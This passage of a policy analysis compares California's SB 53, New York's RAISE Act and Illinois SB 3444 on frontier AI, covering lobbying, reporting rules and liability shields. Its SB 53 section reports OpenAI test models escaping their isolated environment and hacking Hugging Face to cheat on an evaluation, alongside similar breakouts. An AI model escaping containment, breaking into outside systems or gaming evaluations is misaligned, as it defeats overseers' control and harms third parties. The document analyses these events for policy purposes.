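Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, while the stronger text was still under discussion. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not mention SB 53 by name. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements once they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code,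 and it had already committed to testing with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane argued that national bodies could run tests involving classified or sensitive information that a state could not, and that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors.

In the letter, Lehane raised liability only on behalf of startups, warning that "a liability regime" could push them out of California. He asked the state to exempt them from rules that larger companies could more easily bear. SB 53 did not create a liability regime.

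The proposal would have let a signature count as compliance with state law. The legislature accepted a much narrower version. Under the signed law, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as California's, and a developer may follow those instead. The option covers only incident reports, and failing to meet the federal standard counts as a violation of SB 53. This clause was not in the July text, but the committee did not say whether OpenAI's letter had prompted it.

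Accounts of OpenAI's stance differ somewhat. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against the bill. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it. OpenAI, Meta and Google do not appear on the committee's September list of supporters and opponents. The official record therefore gives no position for Meta on SB 53, although Meta openly opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was the only leading developer on the list.

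### The trade associations' objections

Most of the public opposition came from trade associations. The Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that companies could face liability or investigation over what a model might enable. It also said the planning duties would burden startups with preparing for unrealistic scenarios, and it objected to a $100 million computing-cost threshold that the bill's July text did not contain.

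The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association took the softer position of "oppose unless amended". In July they had compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. By September they acknowledged improvements, but still wanted:

- coverage based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size
- no duties for the original developer once an unrelated company had substantially modified a model
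- stronger protection for trade secrets, and less frequent reports on internal use
- no special whistleblower rules for one industry
- at least 60 days to correct a violation, and no $1 million penalties for paperwork errors

The working group's report, which they quoted at length, supported their first point. But their main example, DeepSeek, does not help them much, because removing the revenue test would not have brought its latest models under the law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that those models fell below the computing threshold. Federal testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models, and their safeguards far easier to bypass. Outside analysts thought at the time that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

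The complaint about penalties was stronger. A developer that filed a document late could in theory face the same maximum penalty as one that lied about a dangerous model, since the legislature had removed the penalty tiers that separated them in the July version of the bill. A court would still have to consider the severity of the violation.

### Was the compromise worth making?

The Secure AI Project and its allies, who sponsored the bill, wrote in July that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", which they considered a strength. Companies had promised to manage severe risks, but nothing required them to tell the public how or to report serious incidents. A law could turn those promises into duties without making the state decide which technical precautions were best. Wiener said the bill would show that "safety does not stifle success".

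Some skeptics of regulation also liked the approach. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, preferred SB 53 to SB 1047 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* because it left room for experiments while giving the state information about emerging risks. The foundation added that the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out.

Critics saw the same modesty as a failure. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech lobbying had weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions had been traded away. Winshell's December article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), focused on late amendments that narrowed who could claim protection. The committee confirmed that the amended bill did not protect contractors. Their exclusion matters in particular because developers hire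 outsiders to attack their models and look for weaknesses, and these people may see dangerous behavior early.

The critics are right that the final law requires little independent verification. The working group wanted outsiders to test companies' claims, but the law only requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders. It still gives the state new information, especially on incidents and developers' internal use of their models.

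Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York later moved its bill closer to California's text. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The first alleged breach

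SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached the "high" level, and the Midas Project saw no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before release.

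OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify the wording in the model's safety report. In that report, according to Fortune, OpenAI said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision.

This dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53: because the law enforces a company's own words, vague wording makes a breach harder for the state to prove and lets the company explain later what it meant. The abandoned audit clause would have asked auditors to identify unclear passages, but only from 2030. A court could still reject OpenAI's reading, but no penalty or lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have followed by early December 2026, so nobody has tested how strictly a judge would interpret a framework.

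### The Hugging Face hack and the gap in incident reporting

A more serious test came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-source AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI itself revealed the hack, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that none of these incidents triggered California's disclosure rules.

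SB 53 defines four kinds of reportable incident. Two require death or injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. The fourth doesn't require a victim, but the model must have deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that escapes from a test environment through a software flaw does not clearly meet that description.

The bill's July 2025 text would have given the state a stronger basis for requiring a report. It covered loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, although someone would still have had to show that the break-in caused such damage. It would also have required a report when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and paused some of its work on the model. Reaching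 that threshold was not a reportable incident under the signed law.

Other states turned to older laws. In an August 4 letter to OpenAI, a group of attorneys general objected that the company had not confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says the group thought OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. These laws apply to companies in general, whether or not a catastrophe has occurred.

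On August 21, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and expose confidential information. It also sought stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would go beyond disclosure to regulate how companies behave, but the request did not include new liability or outside audits. A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted signing another framework to count as compliance.

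Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though the protections might still be necessary. The moat would be limited at first if the duties applied only to large developers, but Kimura worried that they would later be extended to others. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the proposal because many policymakers still did not realize that a model could be dangerous before release.

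*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Wiener called the law's failure to cover the OpenAI hack a mistake. OpenAI had made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether there was time to change the law.

### What the state has learned so far

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymized summary is not due until 2027. The summaries on internal use are also confidential, and the law does not require a yearly public digest of them.

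*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, still treated basic questions as open. California had to settle how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the policies should cover and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The guide defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and calls it a "critical first step", but says California must build its capacity for independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

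Several contributors have a stake in the law's success. Cuéllar helped lead the original working group and has since joined Anthropic, the bill's main corporate supporter. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. These ties make their admission that incident reporting needs work more persuasive.

SB 53 requires a yearly review in which the Department of Technology recommends which models and developers the law should cover. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. The department does not have to consider which incidents developers must report, so the legislature will probably have to act separately to close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed.

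## New York's RAISE Act: what changed between passage and signature

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, on June 12, 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. State senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Like the vetoed SB 1047, it would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, after the sponsors agreed to replace it with a text based largely on SB 53. She signed that replacement, a chapter amendment, on March 27, 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026).

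The bill had already lost several provisions before the June votes. The version the New York State Senate first printed in March 2025 required a yearly outside audit, protected whistleblowers, including contractors, and voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Penalties could reach 5 per cent of a developer's total computing costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. The legislature dropped the audit, whistleblower and contract provisions and replaced the percentages with fixed limits, which lowered the maximum penalty for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on computing. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists the audit and the whistleblower section among the changes made by the chapter amendment, but the bill that reached Hochul contained neither.

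### The June bill and the law that replaced it

The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the entire June text. The table compares the two versions and shows which new terms match California's law.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Enacted in March 2026 | Origin of the enacted terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of catastrophic harm is unreasonable | No ban | California has no ban either |
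| Safety plan | Must describe "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten subjects | California, apart from the quoted words |
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | California |
| Catastrophic harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | California |
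| Reportable incidents | Catastrophic harm, or events that give "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk of it | Four kinds of critical safety incident | California |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York for the first, California for the second |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | California for the first, New York for the second |
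| State body | Attorney general and homeland security division receive documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services | New York |
| Starting date | 90 days after signature | January 1, 2027 | New York |
| Suits by injured people | No private right of action; existing remedies remain | The same | Already in the June bill |

Removing the release ban changed what the state could enforce. The June bill required a developer to have "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk, whatever its own plan contained, while the enacted law, like California's, requires it only to publish a plan and follow it. In the second version of the hospital example, the company never promised an outside test and admitted that it had run none. New York's attorney general could have sued over an unreasonable risk under the June bill, but probably has no case under the enacted law.

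The ban would also have covered some uses inside a company, because the June bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it. The enacted definition covers only making a model available to others. The enacted law also dropped the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions for violations.

Both versions give developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learn of it or have good reason to believe it has happened. But the enacted law covers far fewer incidents. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of catastrophic harm. Under the enacted law, it is reportable only if someone has died or been injured as a result. Gounardes's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had written the original clause "to close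 a loophole", because they considered such a theft enough of a warning in itself. The clause on models that deceive their developers, also copied from California, does not require a victim, so the newspaper was not quite right to describe the new reporting rule as applying only after harm has occurred.

The narrower definition leaves out incidents like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which two OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked the company. The June bill covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of increased risk, which fairly describes the break-in. OpenAI might still have argued that the bill did not apply, because it covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. The enacted law has that limit too, and it has the same gap in incident reporting as California's.

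The revenue test matters most for companies that train powerful models before they have much to sell. *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's startup, which was thought to be doing large training runs without revenue. As in California, such a company now has only the lighter duties and faces no civil penalty for failing to meet them.

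The new text also dropped a clause on knowledge distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. According to Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the clause was aimed at companies like China's DeepSeek, and one person who had seen the governor's proposal complained that it "let China off the hook". Dropping the clause mattered less than it sounds, because the June bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and a company that had only made a cheap imitation would have been exempt anyway.

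The enacted law is stricter than the June bill in some respects. It has a lower casualty threshold and requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bans developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, even unknowingly, unless they did so reasonably and in good faith. The June bill banned only knowingly false statements, and only in or about the documents it required.

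Under both versions, victims cannot sue under the act itself but can still sue under ordinary tort law. Both also let a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The June bill might have helped plaintiffs indirectly, since breaking a safety statute counts against a defendant and the bill's ban on unreasonable risk was close to the test for negligence. A breach of a publication duty is harder to connect to an injury.

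The stricter June text appears to have been in force for about a week. It was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, and Hochul signed the replacement, which changed the starting date, eight days later.

### The campaign against the bill

On May 12, 2025, eight organizations, including the trade associations NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), signed a joint letter opposing the March version of the bill. The letter, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), argued that audits would burden smaller developers and that penalties set as a percentage of computing costs would punish research. Like the opponents of SB 1047, the signatories also objected to holding developers responsible for other people's misuse. The legislature then removed the audits and those penalties, but the associations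 still wanted a veto.

In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, sent to Hochul on June 17, Hedger (2025) argued for NetChoice that the bill would punish developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors". CCIA (2025) objected the same day that developers would be liable for actions "out of their control". Both complaints described the June text poorly, because it counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The liability was also a penalty payable to the state. Hedger's complaint that the standard was ambiguous was stronger, because the bill did not define an "unreasonable risk" and the attorney general could have sought $10 million before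 anyone was hurt.

Hedger also argued that requiring companies to describe how they would reduce catastrophic harm might be compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. A federal appeals court had accepted a similar argument in 2024, in a NetChoice case about a California law on websites. The objection is to required disclosure itself, so it would also apply to the enacted law and to SB 53. A company that wants transparency rules instead of liability cannot easily make this argument.

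Investors paid for much of the advertising. According to Transformer, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads on the RAISE Act more than six million times. Bores said he had given the leading AI companies a draft a year earlier and that some had engaged seriously with it. He complained that California venture capital groups had declined to propose changes and then paid to kill the bill.

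A smaller ad campaign against the bill drew attention because of its sponsor, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Intel but also New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon. The ads began on November 23 under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), published in The Verge on December 23, reported that the Alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the ads, which may have reached more than two million people, according to Meta's ad library. Field asked several of the universities whether they knew of the campaign, and none commented before publication.

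The AI Alliance's main concern was open models. Its campaign page, *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, repeated the objection made to SB 1047 that developers cannot control what others do with such models, and warned that developers might stop releasing them. The foreseeability test only partly answers this objection, because some misuse of an open model is easy to foresee but very hard to prevent. However, the page was wrong about who would be affected. It said the act would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model, but omitted the requirement of more than $100 million in total spending. It also said there was no exception for research and development, although the release duties did not apply to using a model to develop or evaluate it.

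Supporters organized too. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favor of the bill, and 84 per cent of New Yorkers polled supported it. On December 12, in the Tech Oversight Project's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025), a group of parents asked Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media.

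### Hochul's rewrite and what the sponsors recovered

By then Hochul had sent back a proposal that replaced the whole bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53. AI companies had been asking for a closer match with California, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). But Lapowsky's sources said the proposal went further than the state's tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had wanted, because the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording. One source saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because large developers already had to meet the same requirements in California.

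In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the June bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That criticism has some force against terms such as "appropriate safeguards". But she also described the agreed changes in the memo as "certain clarifications" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025), which greatly understates them, since they repealed every section of the bill.

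The sponsors won back several points in the last days of negotiation. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for incident reports and would have required them only once an incident had definitely occurred. The sponsors restored the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report on a reasonable belief. They also added "in detail" to the rules on safety plans and replaced California's "approaches" with "handles". Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million limit on penalties, but the sponsors secured a $3 million limit for repeat violations.

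Their largest gain was probably the new office. Large developers must pay for it, register with it every two years and disclose their major owners. Without a current registration they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, though the specific penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. The office can also make rules, and may consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to require reports of escapes like the one in July 2026, whereas California will probably need a new statute to do so. A developer would no doubt argue that the office cannot expand a list of incidents that the legislature chose to keep short.

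The Verge's headline called the bill "defanged". The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California's law matched its text by about 95 per cent and that the two laws were nearly indistinguishable in effect. Gounardes, by contrast, called the result "the strongest law in the country". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors' press release from the day of the signing, listed the protections that went beyond California's but did not mention the release ban or the deal to rewrite the bill.

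"Defanged" fairly describes the changes to the rules on conduct. The state can no longer act against a developer under this law merely because its model is too dangerous to release. The sponsors are right that New York's law is stronger than California's on deadlines, repeat penalties and rulemaking, but it is weaker on whistleblowers, whom it does not protect. Gounardes later acknowledged the loss on incident reporting, saying of Hochul's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," and promised to try again.

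### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

Anthropic criticized the June bill without formally opposing it. Co-founder Jack Clark said days after the vote that some key definitions were too broad or unclear and that the bill posed "a real risk to smaller companies", according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Clark also thought that the 72-hour reporting deadline was too short, that minor technical violations might lead to large fines, and that companies might get no chance to correct a deficient plan. He wanted state bills to focus narrowly on transparency. Bores called parts of this misleading. The bill applied only to companies with more than $100 million in computing costs, courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and the financial industry already had a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks.

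The enacted law addressed Clark's complaints about fines and the definition of an incident, but it kept the deadline and added no period for corrections. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic asked Hochul for these changes.

OpenAI did not sign the May letter and seems to have taken no public position on the June text. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies expressed support at the signing. Chris Lehane of OpenAI still preferred a single federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction". Both companies welcomed having similar laws in two large states. They were therefore endorsing the agreed version, which did not include the release ban. Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) also praised the alignment with California, although the group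 had earlier preferred some of the original wording.

### The super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the bill's sponsor, was also running for Congress in Manhattan, which gave the bill's opponents another way to pressure him. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it announced that it would target Bores, who told CNBC that the group wanted to "bury" anyone who pushed back, according to Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025).

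The super PAC's first attack ad appeared in December, the same week Hochul sent back the rewritten bill and more than six months before the primary. In the ad, the super PAC said the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and "crush innovation". One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions, which does not quite address the suggestion that Hochul feared attack ads. Hochul also benefited from fundraising on the other side, as Bores had helped host an event that raised nearly $250,000 for her reelection.

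Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Anthropic backed rival super PACs that spent millions of dollars defending Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act. The money opposing him came from groups tied to OpenAI's investors and to Brockman, so not all of it was OpenAI's own spending. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had welcomed the act in December.

Groups linked to the two companies spent more than $23 million on messages for and against Bores, according to WYSU (2026), but the total does not show which side spent more. Bores finished second in the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, behind fellow assemblymember Micah Lasher and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. The advertising seems mainly to have made Bores better known in a crowded field, so his loss is weak evidence that the attacks worked. Lasher also supported the RAISE Act and had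 co-sponsored it, but he did not attract the same attacks.

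## Illinois SB 3444: protection from lawsuits in return for a published safety plan

On February 4, 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published a safety framework and a report on each new model, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Legislators in California and New York, by contrast, added disclosure duties without changing tort law.

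### The terms of the exchange

The bill covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. SB 1047 had required both thresholds to be met. The bill had no revenue test, so both startups and the largest companies could have claimed the protection.

The shield covered only harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. The model also had to have caused or materially enabled the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to have acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) described the shield as covering any harm of the required size, which is too broad. If a criminal had directed a model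 through a $2 billion cyberattack, for example, the victims could still have sued the developer.

Oddly, the size condition meant that ordinary tort law would still have governed an accident that injured 99 people, but the shield would have applied to one that injured 100. California and New York use similar thresholds to identify harms that justify extra duties, whereas SB 3444 used its threshold to reduce developers' liability.

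In return, the developer had to publish a safety framework, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report at release. The framework needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects:

- tests for foreseeable catastrophic harm
- the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous
- its precautions and how it judges whether they work
- whether and how it uses outside assessors
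- its cybersecurity, including protection of unreleased model weights
- how it monitors models that it runs itself
- how it decides that a model needs further assessment

The report had to identify the model, summarize the test results and describe what the company had done about any risks. Companies could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. SB 53 requires companies to explain such redactions and keep the full text, but SB 3444 had no such requirements.

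The bill would not have required companies to publish anything, which explains why Munis found no enforcement measure for the safety plan. A company that published nothing would have stayed under ordinary tort law. The bill banned false statements in one document, a certificate for the attorney general about agreements with federal agencies, but set no penalty for them.

Several clauses made the protection even easier to get. A developer could skip the publications for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that had "produced" a similar framework could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's code of practice, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for testing. This clause did not mention publishing or following the framework, and the federal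 agreement counted regardless of the test results. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" law also counted as compliance with this one, so a company that already obeyed California's SB 53 could have argued that it qualified in Illinois without publishing anything more.

The bill contained no statement of purpose, but laws that offer legal protection in return for published precautions usually assume that a company that announces its precautions and then takes them has acted in good faith, and should lose the protection only for conscious wrongdoing. To prove recklessness instead of negligence, a plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. The bill did not define recklessness or specify which side had to prove it. It also did not limit the protection to suits by victims, so a developer might have used it as a defense against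 the state as well.

### A careless release, with and without the bill

Suppose a developer builds a filter to stop its new model from helping anyone make chemical weapons. In its published framework, the company promises to "test safeguards before release", and its staff test the filter in the company's main app. The day before launch, an engineer's software update accidentally turns the filter off for customers who reach the model through a different channel. A ten-minute check would reveal the fault. Competitors routinely run such checks, but nobody at this company thinks to, and everyone there believes the filter works. An extremist then uses the unprotected channel to get instructions for making a toxic gas and releases it in a Chicago train station, seriously injuring 140 people.

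Under existing law, the victims can sue for negligence, pointing to the competitors' practice and the low cost of the check. The company would blame the extremist, but it could hardly call the attack unforeseeable, because it built the filter to stop such people. The victims would have a serious case, though they would still have to prove that the model's help mattered, and courts have little experience with such claims.

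Under SB 3444, the victims would probably have lost their case against the developer. The harm was large enough for the bill's protection to apply, and it involved a chemical weapon. The company had published its framework and its report, and had arguably followed the framework. It was careless but not reckless, because nobody at the company knew about the fault. The victims could have proved every element of negligence and still collected nothing from the developer. They could have sued the extremist, who could not pay.

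Small changes to the facts would have changed the result:

| Change to the example | Would the shield have applied? |
|---|---|
| The gas injures 90 people and does little damage | No, because the harm is too small |
| The extremist builds an ordinary bomb instead | No, because the weapon is not on the list and a person directed the attack |
| An engineer reports the fault and managers launch anyway | Probably not, because a court could find them reckless |
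| The framework promised the exact check that nobody ran | No, unless the company relied on the European code or a federal agreement |
| After launch, the company fails to do the monitoring its framework describes | Probably, because it had to follow the framework only until release |

The fourth row also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Each specific promise would have added another way to lose protection from lawsuits, while a general promise to test safeguards would have been easy to keep.

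### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a similar exchange in Congress in June 2025. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would have given AI developers immunity from civil suits over errors their products made when professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers or financial advisers used them to serve clients. In return, developers would have had to publish the model's technical documentation and the design specifications that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known limits and failures. As in SB 3444, the immunity would not have covered reckless or willful misconduct.

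Under the RISE Act, however, a trained professional would have been using the model on the client's behalf. A doctor who relied on a bad answer would still have owed the patient competent care, and the patient could still have sued for malpractice. The disclosures would also have helped doctors check a model's answers where it tends to fail. The people in the train station had no professional to sue, and reading the developer's framework would not have helped them avoid the gas.

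### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

Cunningham presented SB 3444 on April 9 to the Senate subcommittee on AI and social media, which he chaired. Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, called the measure "an initiative of OpenAI", and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* attributed the same phrase to the bill's sponsor. The bill's text partly supports this description, because its European and federal routes to compliance are the ones OpenAI (2025) had requested in its August letter to Newsom. But the letter did not ask for immunity, so it does not show who wanted that part of the bill.

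OpenAI told Wired that it supported the bill's approach because the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It told Fortune that it favored efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, would keep working with states while Congress did not act, and hoped state laws would inform a national framework. These are reasons to have companies publish safety plans and to keep state rules consistent, but not reasons why people injured by a company's carelessness should lose their claims against it.

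Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* suggested that lawsuits had sped up OpenAI's efforts to get ahead of new AI laws. Several families were suing the company over relatives who had killed themselves after conversations with ChatGPT. Fear of litigation may well have played a part, but SB 3444 would not have protected OpenAI in those cases, because each involved far fewer than 100 people and no mass-casualty weapon.

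Anthropic publicly opposed the bill in the week of April 13, after working privately to change or kill it, according to Wired. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation should ensure public safety and accountability, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All liability" overstates the protection, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. The phrase is closer to accurate for the largest disasters, where the bill would have shielded developers who were careless but not reckless.

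Anthropic's position was consistent with its 2024 counterproposal on SB 1047, under which a developer's framework had to be sound to serve as a defense. SB 3444 would have shielded a company with a poor framework if the framework addressed the seven subjects and the company followed it. Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans with child protection.

### The case for a shield, and its critics

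OpenAI did not make a detailed public case for the immunity, but a reasonable one exists. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without knowing which precautions a jury will consider sufficient years later. No court has yet decided what reasonable care against an AI-assisted weapons attack requires. With immunity, the developer would know before release what it had to do. Newsom's working group had also suggested that lower liability could be a reward for best practice, but SB 3444 did not require practices to meet any particular standard.

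The shield would also have given developers less certainty about their liability than its supporters might hope, because Illinois can change only its own law. If a pathogen made with a model's help injured people in 20 states, most of them could probably still have sued under the law of the state where they fell ill.

Another argument for limiting liability is that AI catastrophes are hard to insure against. Insurers price a risk by estimating how often losses occur and how large they get, and they have almost no record of AI catastrophes. If a single judgment could exceed a developer's entire worth, insurers may refuse to cover it at any price. This is a real difficulty for small companies, but the argument is much weaker for the leading developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $900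 billion, so a $1 billion judgment would have been about 0.1 per cent of its value. A legislature could also cap damages and require insurance, which would limit a company's exposure and still leave victims with some compensation.

Supporters of developers' immunity also repeat the argument from the SB 1047 debate that the law should target people who misuse models. *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, published by From the New World, calls on Congress to separate users' liability from researchers' and to give developers "good samaritan protections" modeled on internet law. The argument applies to the half of SB 3444 that covered weapons, where a user has usually chosen to do harm, but not to the half that covered models acting with no meaningful human intervention.

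Finally, a shield from lawsuits could encourage companies to publish more about their safety work. This is probably the best argument for the exchange where no disclosure law applies. But by February 2026 the largest developers already had to publish frameworks under California's SB 53, and SB 3444 might have rewarded them without requiring anything new. It could have brought more disclosure from developers below SB 53's revenue threshold.

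SB 3444 let a developer claim protection without anyone having to assess the model first. An early version of California's SB 813 was stricter. As described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), it offered immunity only for models certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. That bill raised questions about who would vet the certifiers, but it did require a judgment from outside the company.

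Anat Lior, a Drexel University law professor who specializes in AI liability, told Fortune that intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where a company's state of mind typically does not matter. She thought the bill set the bar "very low" for developers, since proving that a company intended a harm involving AI would be very hard. Courts have not put AI on the short list of activities subject to strict liability, so she was comparing the bill with what the law might become. Under the shield, developers would also have faced a much lower standard than ordinary negligence. Recklessness would have been somewhat easier to prove than intent, because a company's internal tests and messages may show what it knew.

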